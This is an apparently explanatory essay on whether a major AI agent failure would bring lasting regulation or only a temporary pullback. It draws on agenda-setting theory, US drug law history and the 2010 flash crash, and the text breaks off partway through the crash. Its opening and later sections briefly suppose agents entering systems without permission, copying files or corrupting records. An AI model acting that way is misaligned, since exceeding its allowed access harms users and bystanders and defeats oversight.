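# Will a Major AI Agent Failure Produce Durable Safety Reform or Brief Retrenchment?

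## How disasters change policy, and what counts as lasting change

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by itself, using tools such as a browser, code or accounts. A chatbot's bad advice does harm only if a person acts on it, but an agent acts itself, so its errors directly affect files, payments and other people's computers. A major agent failure is a widely reported event in which an agent, without instructions to do so, causes serious harm or enters systems it had no permission to use. The incidents of 2026 raised a question about AI that people have long asked about disasters, which is whether a shocking failure leads to lasting rules or to a few weeks of caution.

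Durable reform here means a binding rule, a funded body or a settled practice that is still in force and in use after attention has faded and power has changed hands. Brief retrenchment means a temporary pullback, such as a pause, a suspended product or a voluntary promise, that a company or government lifts or ignores once attention fades. Regulation, industry practice and public attitudes can change at different speeds, so one failure might frighten companies for a month, leave the law unchanged and shift public opinion for years. A statute that nobody enforces falls between the two definitions because it is in force but not in use. A durable reform can also be a poor one, and some that followed disasters have little to do with what went wrong.

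AI agents have almost no history to judge from, but political scientists have been arguing since the 1980s about why a few oil spills, earthquakes and reactor accidents changed the law while most did not.

### Kingdon's three streams

John Kingdon, an American political scientist, interviewed people who worked on health care and transport policy. From those interviews he developed the account in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), which describes three concurrent and mostly independent streams of activity. The problem stream consists of conditions that people want government to fix, which come to notice through statistics, complaints about existing programmes, or a crisis. In the policy stream, officials, academics and lobbyists draft and revise proposals. The politics stream consists of elections, the national mood and pressure from interest groups. In *From Agenda Setting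 to Policy Adoption*, Signé (2026) traces the idea to an earlier "garbage can" model of organisations, in which solutions exist before anyone has found a problem they might solve.

A policy window is the short period in which a recognised problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide, so that a law can pass. Someone has to bring these together. Kingdon called such people policy entrepreneurs, and they may be legislators, officials, campaigners or persistent citizens. *Policy Entrepreneurs, Crises, and Policy Change* (Petridou, Sparf and colleagues, 2024) lists having a solution available before drawing attention to the problem among the conditions for their success. The order matters because the window may close before a new proposal can be drafted.

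The response to the attacks of September 11, 2001 closely followed that order, with Congress legislating before it had found out what happened. It quickly passed the USA Patriot Act, and Birkland (2019) points out in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* that many if not most of the act's provisions had been on the wish list of the political right for years. The official commission on the attacks was set up more than a year after them and reported in 2004, when the Patriot Act and a new Department of Homeland Security were already in place.

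An event can also put a problem on the policy agenda without helping a proposal become law. Later scholars whom Signé reviews split Kingdon's window into an agenda window, in which a problem is matched with a proposal, and a decision window, in which the proposal must overcome vetoes, secure enough party votes and survive bargaining.

Signé's review includes two findings about AI. Schiff (2024) found that American policymakers' attention to AI follows public attention on social media when people discuss the economic side of AI, but not when they discuss its ethics. Khanal and colleagues (2025) describe large technology companies as "super policy entrepreneurs", able to promote a problem, offer the solution and pay for the lobbying. If that is right, the proposal most ready for use after an agent failure may well come from the company that built the agent.

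### Focusing events

Kingdon noticed that problems often need a push to get policymakers' attention, and he called that push a focusing event. He used the term broadly, to cover disasters, symbols that catch on (the CAT scanner came to stand for the rising cost of medicine) and politicians' personal experiences. Thomas Birkland, a political scientist who studies the politics of disasters, limited it to disasters. He defined a focusing event as a sudden, relatively rare event that does harm or reveals the possibility of future harm. The harm falls on a definable place or community of interest, and policymakers and the public learn of the event at virtually the same time.

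These conditions exclude many events. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) concluded in *During Disaster* that the COVID-19 pandemic did not meet them, because experts had expected a pandemic, it unfolded over months and it struck everywhere. The condition that everyone learns of the event at the same time may matter most for AI agents. An industry that learns of a disaster when everyone else does has no time to prepare its account, but an AI developer can read its own logs and so may know of a failure long before anyone outside has reason to look.

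*After Disaster* (Birkland 1997) compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and finds that each has its own politics. Earthquakes and hurricanes are both natural and both wreck towns, but the politics that follow them differ. Seismologists and structural engineers form an organised profession with its own ideas about safe building. From 1977 onwards they had a federal earthquake programme to defend, and a new earthquake gave them an occasion to ask for more. Hurricanes had no comparable body of specialists pressing Congress for prevention, and the debate after a storm tended to settle on relief money. An organised community keeps proposals ready between disasters, supplies witnesses when one happens, and remains after reporters have left. According to Signé's summary of Birkland's findings, the same kind of event can have different effects depending on how much interest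 the public already takes, how clear the causes and harms are, and whether organised groups are ready to mobilise.

Harm is clearer after an oil spill than after a nuclear accident. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost coolant and partly melted down. The accident did no visible damage and, by all accounts, killed nobody. Birkland found that the nuclear industry was far more willing to appear before Congress after this accident than the oil industry was after its worst spill. The nuclear industry's representatives presented the accident as a success, arguing that redundant safety systems had worked. Many agent failures will probably look more like Three Mile Island than like an oil spill. There is nothing to photograph when an agent copies files, and a developer who caught the agent before it did worse can plausibly argue that the safeguards worked.

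### The Exxon Valdez and the Oil Pollution Act

In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Prince William Sound, Alaska, and spilled about eleven million gallons of crude oil. Birkland recounts that legislation on oil spill clean-up had by then been stuck in Congress for fourteen years. In Kingdon's terms, the policy stream was full, because drafts already existed and people knew both the drafts and the objections to them.

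The spill changed the politics around those drafts. By then, broadcasters could send live pictures from the site to the rest of the country, showing oiled birds and sea mammals in what Americans thought of as untouched wilderness. Birkland wonders whether the same spill would have had as much influence twenty years earlier, and suggests that in an industrial harbour it might have been seen as more pollution on an already dirty coast. Both sides understood that the more the debate focused on Alaska, the worse the industry's position became. Environmental groups testified in Congress more often than before and named particular spills, while oil company representatives appeared less often and talked about oil spills in general.

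President George H. W. Bush signed the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990, about seventeen months after the Exxon Valdez ran aground. It required double hulls on new tankers and raised the amounts that spillers have to pay. DeLeo and colleagues treat it as a case of lasting institutional change, and the act remains in force. The spill broke a deadlock over an existing bill. Without that bill, the same pictures might have led to hearings and little else.

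### Punctuated equilibrium

A major statute after fourteen years of inaction fits a common pattern, and Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones built their theory of punctuated equilibrium around it. In this theory, policy stays nearly still for long periods and then changes in rare, large jumps. They took the name from palaeontology, where it describes species that stay the same for ages and then change quickly.

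Periods of stable policy begin when a small, closed circle of officials, legislators and firms controls both the accepted view of an issue and access to the places where decisions are made. Baumgartner and Jones call this a policy monopoly. Civilian nuclear power in the United States had one. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and oversaw reactors, and a single joint committee handled the subject in Congress. The technology's public image suited everyone involved. Baumgartner and Jones (1991) recall in *The Politics of Disequilibrium* that Americans in 1955 believed atomic electricity would be "too cheap to meter".

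The difficulty of passing legislation then protects the existing arrangement. Holding a hearing is easier than scheduling a vote, and getting a bill through one house of Congress is easier than getting it enacted. Each step takes effort and bargaining, so small complaints fail along the way and the pressure behind them builds.

A change in the issue's image or in the venue where it is decided breaks the monopoly, and one change usually brings the other. Once people came to see reactors as dangerous, more congressional committees claimed a say, and each gave critics a new place to be heard. When attention to an issue rises, most of the new attention is critical, and it attracts more critical attention.

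Policy then changed abruptly. In the mid-1970s, several committees and a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission replaced the small group that had controlled nuclear policy. The commission had a duty to regulate the industry and much less of a duty to promote it. Baumgartner and Jones, whom Birkland quotes, judged that the civilian nuclear option was for all practical purposes dead by 1974. Many people still blame the industry's collapse on the Three Mile Island accident, which happened five years later, and this shows how easily people can credit a disaster with a change that was already well under way.

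Policy can also jump without a disaster. *Policy Punctuations in American Political Institutions* (Jones, Sulkin and Larsen, 2003) opens with the example of Social Security, the American public pension system. Between 1939 and 1950, two presidents asked for its expansion, advisory commissions recommended it, and members of Congress introduced 54 bills in 1941 alone, but Congress passed only two very minor adjustments. Then, in 1950, it raised benefits by 77 percent and greatly expanded coverage.

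Jones and colleagues compare this to the earth's crust. Friction holds the plates in place as they press against each other, and the pressure is released in many tiny tremors and a few enormous earthquakes, with proportionately few in between. In their equation for an institution without friction, the response R is proportional to the incoming signal S, so that R = βS, where β is the benefit of responding. Friction subtracts a fixed amount C, giving R = βS − C. The institution then does not respond until βS is larger than C, however real the problem is.

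Researchers can't observe every signal that reaches a government, so they test the theory on outputs such as budgets. Jones and colleagues calculated the inflation-adjusted, year-to-year percentage change in every category of the US federal budget from 1947 to 2000, then pooled the results. If a government weighed many independent signals and adjusted in proportion, these changes would form a normal distribution, or bell curve. The actual distribution has a much taller peak around the average, because most budgets barely move in most years. It also has thin shoulders, because moderate changes are scarce, and fat tails, because very large increases and cuts occur far more often than in a normal distribution.

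A single number, kurtosis, measures how far a distribution departs from the bell in this way:

k = [Σ(X − μ)⁴ / n] / [Σ(X − μ)² / n]²

Here X is one yearly change, μ is the mean of all the changes and n is the number of changes. The fourth power gives extreme changes much more weight, so a change ten times as far from the mean as another adds ten thousand times as much to the numerator. Every normal curve has a kurtosis of 3, whatever its width. Changes in federal budget authority, the legal permission to spend that Congress grants, had a kurtosis of 85.29. Some other results from Jones and colleagues give a sense of scale.

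| Distribution of changes in | Kurtosis |
|---|---|
| Any normal curve | 3 |
| Votes for the House of Representatives | 3.67 |
| Dow Jones share index | 7.63 |
| Presidential executive orders, by topic | 9.75 |
| *New York Times* stories, by topic | 10.18 |
| Federal statutes, by topic | 23.81 |
| House committee hearings, by topic | 29.28 |
| Federal budget authority | 85.29 |

The harder it is to act, the more change generally comes in rare, large jumps. Markets and elections, where each person decides alone, score near the bottom on kurtosis, and budgets score highest. Baumgartner (2009) found the same ordering within each of several countries, and *A general empirical law of public budgets* extends the budget pattern to many Western democracies, both parliamentary and presidential. The fit is imperfect, since statutes should score higher than hearings but do not. Executive orders score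 low, perhaps because one person can sign them, though the next president can revoke them just as easily. Kurtosis is also sensitive to extreme values, so Jones and colleagues excluded changes above 1,000 percent, a handful of which would have dominated the result.

The measure has a larger gap for judging whether reform lasts, because fat tails are good evidence that big jumps happen but no evidence that they persist. A spending category that triples one year and falls back the next adds two large changes to the tails, while one that triples and stays there adds only one.

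### The issue-attention cycle

In "Up and Down with Ecology", a 1972 essay on environmental concern, the economist Anthony Downs argued that public interest in a problem goes through a cycle. At first only specialists care. Then the public goes through what Downs called "alarmed discovery", often after a dramatic event, and becomes very confident that society can fix the problem. People slowly realise what the fix would cost and who would have to pay. Interest declines and moves to another problem, and the first one gets little attention for a long time, usually without having been solved.

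Anyone who prefers the existing rules can use this cycle. According to Birkland, those who want change have to push as many proposals as they can while alarm is high, but their opponents need only defend the existing rules and wait. After school shootings, the National Rifle Association and its allies argue that it is wrong to exploit a tragedy for political gain and unwise to legislate in haste, and both arguments help delay legislation. A voluntary pause by an AI company after an agent failure could also cause delay, whatever the company's motive, because it would meet the demand for action in the weeks when that demand is strongest.

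The range of possible responses also narrows as the weeks pass. After the 1999 shooting at Columbine High School in Colorado, people blamed guns, video games, music, parents and underfunded schools. Congress could not easily restrict entertainment, did not run schools and would not pass effective gun control. It settled on harsher penalties for school shooters and more money for school security, which were among the few things it could do.

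DeLeo and colleagues contrast Downs's view that concern rises and falls with Birkland's view that an event can permanently change institutions and attitudes. The contrast is a little too sharp, because Downs also observed that agencies and programmes created at the height of concern usually outlive it and continue to have some effect. His theory predicts that attention will fade, but whether reform fades too depends on whether anyone used the period of concern to create agencies or programmes that can keep running without that attention.

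### Focusing only in hindsight

If scholars call an event "focusing" because policy changed after it, they exclude events that weren't followed by policy change. The claim that focusing events change policy is then true by definition and explains nothing.

Birkland accepts that nobody can know how focal an event was until its effects have had time to appear, so he speaks of *potential* focusing events. Observers can judge immediately whether an event qualifies, from features such as its suddenness, the number of deaths, the value of the damage and the number of people who might reasonably be affected. The researcher separately determines, by counting, whether Congress and the press then paid more attention. Events that meet every condition but change nothing stay in the data as failures.

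This keeps the theory from being circular but makes it less useful for prediction. Birkland has looked for effects within two years of an event, though he grants that some take much longer. By that standard, the incidents of 2026 cannot be judged until 2028 at the earliest. He also concedes that researchers tend to choose fields where disasters are common, which may bias the results, and he now thinks his early theory was too mechanical. He once supposed that an event clarifies what went wrong, but September 11 and Columbine persuaded him that it can just as easily multiply the explanations, each tied to someone's preferred remedy.

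### Four questions for each case

The theories reduce to four questions that apply to any disaster, whether the cause was a drug, a trading program or an AI agent.

Whether a disaster changes policy depends partly on what people had proposed beforehand. A draft bill, a technical standard or a rule already working in another country gives policymakers something to adopt while the political opportunity lasts. Fourteen years of oil spill bills are much better preparation than a promise to study the matter.

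Assessing a disaster's effect on policy requires knowing what lawmakers or companies adopted and how soon. The dates help show whether the event caused the change or came after one was already well under way, as Three Mile Island did. The content of the measures also matters. DeLeo and colleagues warn that a new law does not prove that anyone learned anything, since many post-disaster laws simply send more money to existing programmes.

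Public attention fades, so a reform needs defenders with a continuing reason to care about it. These could be an agency with a budget, a profession, organised victims, or firms that have already paid to comply and would resent a competitor that had not. The Oil Pollution Act, for example, provided for citizens' councils in Alaska, funded by the oil industry, to monitor the tankers and terminals.

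Judging whether a reform lasted means checking what remains of it years later, after an election or two, and not only whether the law is still in force. US disaster policy in the 1990s is an example. After the Midwest floods of 1993, the Federal Emergency Management Agency under President Clinton began to promote mitigation, meaning work done in advance to limit damage. This led to Project Impact, a scheme of local partnerships between government and business. Birkland (2009) writes in *Disasters, Catastrophes, and Policy Failure in the Homeland Security Era* that the next administration dropped the scheme in 2001 as frivolous, and that its defenders had little evaluation data to answer with. The Disaster Mitigation Act of 2000 remained law, but Congress put less money into it, made local governments compete for the grants and raised the share they had to pay themselves.

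## Drug disasters: Elixir Sulfanilamide, thalidomide and Vioxx

American drug law is one of the longest tests of whether reform after a disaster lasts. Congress rewrote the law in 1938, after the medicine Elixir Sulfanilamide poisoned and killed about a hundred people, and again in 1962, after the sedative thalidomide deformed thousands of babies, nearly all of them abroad. It added to the law in 2007, three years after the popular painkiller Vioxx turned out to cause heart attacks. All three statutes are still in force, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) still relies on them whenever a company wants to sell a new medicine.

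### A poison called an elixir

By 1937 doctors were using sulfanilamide, the first of the sulfa drugs, against streptococcal infections. It came as tablets and powder, but in June a salesman for the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee reported that customers in the South wanted a liquid. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) describes how the company's chief chemist found that the drug would dissolve in diethylene glycol, a chemical normally used as antifreeze. The company's laboratory checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, and Massengill sent out 633 shipments. Nobody tested the mixture on animals or looked up the solvent, though medical journals had already reported that diethylene glycol could damage the kidneys.

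On October 11 doctors in Tulsa, Oklahoma, reported deaths to the American Medical Association, and the FDA heard of them three days later from a physician in New York. By then Massengill had telegraphed more than a thousand salesmen, druggists and doctors to ask for the product back, without warning them that it could kill. It sent a stronger message only when the FDA insisted. Almost all of the agency's 239 inspectors and chemists then searched for the bottles. At one establishment they read through 20,000 sales slips. They recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons. Wax (1995), in *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act*, puts the deaths at 105. The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* reports that 71 were adults and 34 were children.

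The Food and Drugs Act of 1906 punished false labels but did not forbid the sale of a dangerous drug. The FDA could legally seize the medicine only because "elixir" meant a solution in alcohol, and this one contained none. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the FDA could not have seized it. The firm's owner regretted the deaths but said he did not feel "any responsibility on our part".

### The bill that had waited since 1933

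A bill to replace the 1906 act had been in Congress since June 12, 1933, when Senator Royal Copeland of New York introduced it. David Cavers, a law professor who had helped draft it, recounts in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938* (1939) that hardly anyone doubted some law would pass, so the industries concentrated on keeping it narrow. They fought over whether the FDA could seize a suspect product in many places at once, and whether the FDA or the Federal Trade Commission should police advertising. Apple growers, whose fruit carried traces of lead and arsenic spray, wanted courts to be able to overrule the agency's factual findings. The *New York Times* put the bill on its front page only once in five years, when it reported a disturbance in the Senate galleries.

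No version of the bill before the disaster required approval before a drug went on sale. The drafters' task was to revise the law within its existing framework, under which the FDA policed offences after they occurred. Cavers later concluded from the bill's struggles that a licensing system would have been politically out of reach. He also conceded that the elixir might well have killed people even if Congress had passed one of the earlier bills, although the FDA would have had firmer grounds to seize it.

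Congress responded to the deaths by adding a new section to an old bill. Walter Campbell, who ran the FDA, immediately argued that the deaths showed the need for a law requiring medicines to be safe when used as directed. Copeland introduced a separate measure on new drugs, which the Senate passed without debate, and a fuller House version went into the main bill. President Roosevelt signed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act on June 25, 1938, a little over eight months after the first reports from Tulsa.

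The act introduced the first, weak form of pre-market approval. Before selling a new drug, a company had to send the government its safety tests, the drug's full composition, a description of how it was made, and the proposed label. Officials could refuse the application if the tests were inadequate or showed that the drug was unsafe. If officials did nothing for 60 days, the company could start selling the drug, though they could extend that period to 180 days if they needed more time.

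*Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (Carpenter and Sin, 2007) discusses the "tragedy narrative" of regulation, in which a dramatic event outrages the public and pushes politicians to act. This narrative competes with the theory that industries capture regulation and shape it to suit themselves. The 1938 Act fits the tragedy narrative only in part. By Cavers's account, most of the public never knew the bill existed, and five months after it became law, consumer groups were still writing to the FDA asking about its progress. The deaths also didn't settle older disputes. In March 1938, soon after the deaths, Congress left drug advertising to the Federal Trade Commission, as much of the industry wanted. The disaster led to the one provision that directly addressed it, and that provision passed quickly because a bill was already moving through Congress.

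### Thalidomide and the bill about prices

The German company Chemie Grünenthal released thalidomide as a sedative in the late 1950s, and doctors soon gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis* reports sales in 46 countries before the ban of November 1961. *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* reports more than 10,000 birth defects worldwide.

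The United States escaped most of this because of the 1938 Act. Frances Kelsey, a recently hired FDA medical officer, refused to approve the drug because the safety evidence was more anecdotal than clinical. But companies could still hand out unapproved drugs for "investigational" use, and about 20,000 Americans took thalidomide that way. According to the FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development*, the manufacturer had supplied 1,200 doctors without the agency's knowledge, and 17 babies in the country were born with deformities as a result.

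Meanwhile, Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee was focused on drug prices. His antitrust subcommittee began investigating them in 1959, and in April 1961 he introduced a bill that would have made drug companies license their patents to competitors. Wilbur Cohen, who managed health legislation for President Kennedy, recalled in a National Library of Medicine interview, *Wilbur J. Cohen* (1974), that Kennedy suggested a compromise with Kefauver on patents. Cohen replied that it would not win a single vote in committee. In the late spring of 1962, he instead negotiated in a room beside the office of the committee's chairman, James Eastland. The key people there were Lloyd Cutler, a lawyer for the drug industry, and the Republican members' counsel. Kefauver's staff were absent. Cohen did not regret dealing with Cutler, because he believed the senators would otherwise have left to consult the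 industry and returned the next day.

A reduced bill, without compulsory licensing, reached the Senate on July 19. Four days earlier, a front-page *Washington Post* story had presented Kelsey as the woman who kept a bad drug off the market, and Capital & Main credits that story with reviving Kefauver's cause. Kennedy warned Americans to check their medicine cabinets. According to Eastland in the Congressional Record (1962), the "tragic thalidomide episode" then reopened the bill, the president sent seven amendments on August 4, and the committee voted unanimously on August 20 to strengthen it. Both houses passed it unanimously, and Kennedy signed it on October 10, 87 days after the *Post* story. The historian who introduces Cohen's interview thinks there would probably have been no law without thalidomide.

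The 1962 amendments, named after Kefauver and Representative Oren Harris, changed the terms of entry:

- Companies had to prove that a drug worked, using adequate and well-controlled studies, as well as that it was safe.
- People who took part in trials had to give informed consent.
- A company could no longer start selling because the FDA had failed to answer in time. It needed an actual approval.
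- The FDA had to go back over drugs it had cleared for safety alone between 1938 and 1962 and judge whether they worked.

The law also required regular factory inspections and reports of serious side effects, and it gave the FDA control over prescription drug advertising. By 1984, the agency had reviewed 3,443 old drug products and found 1,051 of them ineffective.

In a 2024 article excerpted in Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters*, Charles Hooper and David Henderson complain that Congress used the tragedy to pass rules that would have done little or nothing to prevent it. They have a point about the requirement to prove efficacy, because thalidomide did work as a sedative. That requirement owed more to Kefauver's long-standing complaint about extravagant claims. But the new controls on trials did address how the drug had reached American patients. The law thus combined responses to the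 disaster with measures already sought before it, and left out most of the price controls Kefauver had started with.

Thalidomide was close to a near miss for the United States, where it could easily have done far more harm. It still led to a stronger law than the elixir had, and did so faster. Americans could see photographs of the victims in Europe, and Kelsey gave them a simple account of what had protected them.

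### Vioxx, which passed the test

The FDA approved Vioxx, an arthritis painkiller made by Merck, in 1999. A large trial the next year found more heart attacks among people taking Vioxx than among people taking an older painkiller, naproxen. Merck attributed the difference to naproxen protecting the heart. The FDA could not order a new label, so it negotiated with Merck, and the warning did not appear until 2002. On September 30, 2004, Merck withdrew the drug after a different trial, testing whether Vioxx prevented bowel polyps, found about twice as many heart attacks and strokes among people taking it as among those taking a placebo.

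Nobody could count Vioxx's victims directly, because heart attacks are common and those caused by the drug looked like any others. David Graham, an FDA safety scientist, and colleagues used a Californian health plan's records to estimate how much the drug raised the risk, then applied that figure to national prescriptions. In 2005 they estimated that it had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. Even the lower figure is hundreds of times the elixir's death toll, but it includes nonfatal cases and depends on a statistical model.

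Congress took three years to respond to Vioxx. The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of September 2007 let the agency order companies to run further studies after approval, change a label by a deadline, and restrict how doctors could use a risky drug. Companies also had to publish trial results in a public registry, and the FDA had to build a system, now called Sentinel, to search health records for signs of harm. The measures passed together with a renewal of the expiring fees that companies pay for drug reviews, which both the industry and the agency needed. Vioxx therefore shows that reform can follow a disaster without identifiable victims, but in this case a regulator already existed and Congress had to pass the bill anyway.

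### Why the laws stayed

The kind of rule Congress chose explains most of this. Under the 1906 act, the government had to find a bad drug and go to court, so enforcement depended on money and attention. Under premarket review, a company must bring evidence to the agency and wait before selling any new drug, whether or not the press is interested. If a legislator tries to weaken the system by cutting its staff, approvals will slow, and the companies waiting for them will be the first to complain.

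Premarket approval also gave the FDA a reputation to defend. Daniel Carpenter's *Reputation and Power*, reviewed in Reason's *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, treats the ability to keep new drugs off the market as the agency's most important power and documents how officials worked to extend it. After 1962, according to the FDA's historian John Swann, people began to expect the government to protect them. An official who approves a harmful drug may be called before a Senate committee, but patients who die for lack of a drug still under review seldom know its name. That imbalance makes the agency reluctant to give up premarket approval, and it is also the basis of critics' case against the requirement.

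The companies' attitude to regulation changed too. Cavers wrote that in the 1930s, firms that might have gained from higher standards were more afraid of the burden, but that once the first shock had passed, the industries came to tolerate provisions they had viewed "with abhorrence". Later laws gave them reasons to do more than tolerate regulation. *History of Federal Regulation*, a chronology on a site critical of the FDA, lists the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, the Waxman-Hatch Act of 1984 and the user fee law of 1992. The first gave makers of drugs for rare diseases seven years without a competing version, and the second gave new drugs added protection from copies in return for an easier route for generics. A company gets this protection only if the FDA approves its drug. The cost of trials also keeps out smaller rivals, and doctors and insurers take approval as evidence that a product works.

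According to a 1977 essay in the Cato Institute's archive, drug manufacturers selling in the less regulated markets of Latin America generally made broader claims and disclosed fewer hazards than they did at home. This suggests that concern for their reputation was not enough to make them behave as well without rules.

### Peltzman and the missing drugs

In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that the 1962 law had done more harm than good. Drug companies introduced 233 drugs with new active ingredients in the United States from 1957 to 1961, 93 in the next five years and 76 in the five after that. Peltzman fitted a model to the years before the law, in which the supply of new drugs followed demand with a delay, and used it to predict how many would have appeared without the law. He attributed the whole shortfall to the law. According to Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), his results showed that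 the law had halved the number of new drugs and doubled the cost of developing one, without reducing the share that did not work. He estimated the net cost in preventable sickness and death at $300–400 million a year.

Peltzman's critics offered other explanations for the shortfall in new drugs. Alexander Schmidt, an FDA commissioner, first said that the number of important drugs had held steady, and later that the easier discoveries had been used up everywhere. The economist Stanley Lebergott pointed out that thalidomide had made doctors and companies more cautious, and would have reduced the number of new drugs even "if the entire FDA staff had gone fishing". Others noted that toxicology had become more thorough and expensive independently of the law. Peltzman's method could not separate the effects of any of these factors from those of the law.

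Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (1978), tried to separate them by comparing the United States with Britain. Britain had suffered directly from thalidomide and had access to the same science, but it did not require formal proof of efficacy until 1971. They divided the number of new drugs discovered and introduced in each country by earlier research spending.

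| Period | US: new drugs per $1 million of research | UK: new drugs per $1 million of research |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 0.232 | 0.408 |
| 1962–66 | 0.054 | 0.232 |
| 1966–70 | 0.039 | 0.144 |
| 1970–74 | 0.029 | 0.061 |

*Spending in constant 1963 dollars.*

Research productivity fell about threefold in Britain between the first period and 1966–70, so something other than American law was at work. In the United States it fell sixfold. To measure the difference, Grabowski and colleagues estimated this equation for American companies:

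log(N/E) = −0.49 − 0.85D − 0.10T₁ − 0.15T₂

N is the number of new drugs and E the earlier research spending. D is 0 before the 1962 law and 1 from then on. T₁ and T₂ count the years before and after 1960. The 0.15 is the annual rate of decline in Britain, which the equation imposes on the American figures as the part of the decline not due to the law. The 0.85 is the remaining effect, which is attributed to the law. Because the equation uses natural logarithms, research spending per new drug rose by a factor of e^0.85, or about 2.3. Other versions of the model gave factors as low as 1.8.

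So the law did make new drugs scarcer, but Peltzman blamed it for too much. Grabowski and colleagues attribute somewhat more than a third of the rise in cost to it. They consider this a low estimate, because Britain had also tightened its rules somewhat in 1963. They did not try to count the harm the law prevented. Peltzman's finding on quality is also doubtful. He found that fewer than one in ten new drugs were ineffective both before and after 1962, whereas the FDA failed nearly a third of the older products it reviewed, though many of these were not new chemical entities.

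The efficacy rule has remained law despite decades of criticism. Milton Friedman presented Peltzman's results in *Newsweek* in 1973, and half a century later Hooper and Henderson were still arguing that the rule had caused more deaths than thalidomide. *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise* (2026) makes a related complaint about animal testing. It calls the 1938 and 1962 rules products of "regulatory panic" that locked in a method it considers poor, partly because thalidomide does not cause birth defects in rats and mice. Rules can stay in place after the original reasons for them no longer hold, because laboratories, companies and officials have organised their work around them.

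Congress and the FDA have loosened the approval requirement for new drugs without removing it, mostly by making approval quicker or cheaper. From 1992 the agency could approve drugs for serious diseases on early signs of benefit, and from 1997 the law let it accept one good trial with supporting evidence. *Peltzman Revisited* finds that easier entry for generic drugs after 2017 lowered prices, and that faster vaccine approval in 2020 brought unprecedented net benefits. In 2022 Congress dropped the requirement for animal tests. In June 2025 the FDA announced that it would give chosen companies vouchers for a decision within one or two months instead of ten to twelve.

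### What AI agents share with medicines, and what they lack

An AI developer today is in some ways in Massengill's position. It can usually release an agent without an outside body first judging it safe. It is likely to hear of trouble first, and it chooses the wording of the first warning. Proposals for testing AI models before release also exist already, so Congress would not have to start from nothing after a serious failure.

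The victims of an AI agent failure would often be harder to see than those of the elixir or thalidomide. In 1937 a mother wrote to President Roosevelt about her daughter's death from the elixir, and in 1962 newspapers could print pictures of children harmed by thalidomide. An agent that copies files or corrupts records may hurt thousands of people slightly, and some will never find out. Politically, that kind of harm is closer to Vioxx, though deaths caused by an agent in a hospital would not be.

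The lack of a regulator is probably the larger obstacle. When the elixir began killing people, the FDA had three decades of experience, inspectors across the country and a chief who could identify within weeks the legal power he lacked. Kelsey could refuse thalidomide because the 1938 Act had given her office the power to block new drugs. The United States has no comparable agency with the staff to trace an AI agent's failure and the authority to keep the product off the market. Congress would have to create one while also deciding what it should do, and companies that have never needed approval to sell their products have no stake in keeping such a requirement.

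Agents also change after release, whereas an approved drug keeps the same compound. A developer can update an agent every few weeks, and a customer can connect it to new tools at any time. A single approval before release would cover only the version that officials had tested. The powers Congress gave the FDA in 2007 to demand new studies, change the terms of use and monitor for harm after sale may therefore suit agents better than the premarket safety review introduced in 1938.

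## Automated trading failures: the 2010 flash crash and Knight Capital

Trading firms, like AI developers, keep changing their software and let it act without a person approving each step. Two failures in the United States forced regulators to decide how to handle such software. In the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, share prices collapsed and mostly recovered within half an hour. On August 1, 2012, a faulty program at the broker Knight Capital ran for 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. Nobody died in either failure. They are probably the closest older parallel to an AI agent that does damage before its owner can stop it, although trading programs follow fixed rules while an AI agent works out its own steps.

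### The afternoon of May 6, 2010

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates American stock markets, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something later at a price fixed now. Their staffs published a preliminary account of the crash after twelve days, according to the *Statement by SEC Chairman Schapiro and CFTC Chairman Gensler* (2010), and a full joint report on October 1.

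Their account begins with one large order. At 2:32 p.m., on a day when worries about European debt had already pushed prices down, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. An E-Mini is a future whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies, and selling it protects a shareholder against a general fall. The company gave the job to a program with one instruction about pace, which can be written as

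Q = 0.09 × V

where V is the number of contracts that everyone traded in the previous minute and Q is the number the program tried to sell next. The program took no account of price or of how long the sale lasted.

The rule works if heavy trading means there are plenty of buyers. That afternoon, many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within moments and try to hold very little, and they soon wanted to sell what they had bought. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the staffs described a "hot potato" effect. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, these firms traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49 percent of all trading, but ended up holding only about 200 more than before. Volume had risen without new buyers, and CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) explains that the selling program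 responded to the higher volume by sending more orders. The company finished selling in about twenty minutes, while an earlier sale of the same size had taken it more than five hours.

Other programs spread the fall to the stock market by buying the cheap futures and selling the matching shares. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the E-Mini's exchange paused trading in it for five seconds, and the price steadied when trading resumed. Individual shares had no such safeguard. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy had switched off their programs, so some sell orders met only one-cent placeholder bids that nobody had expected to use. The Dow Jones index fell nearly 1,000 points, briefly erasing $1 trillion in market value. The market-wide halt created after the 1987 crash did not trigger, because it required a fall of at least 10 percent and the market fell about 9 percent. By 3 p.m.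 most shares were back near their earlier prices.

As the markets closed, exchange officials agreed on which trades to cancel. The SEC's chairman, Mary Schapiro, testified later that month that they had cancelled trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 at prices at least 60 percent away from the last price before 2:40, which affected 286 securities. Sales at half the earlier price were not cancelled.

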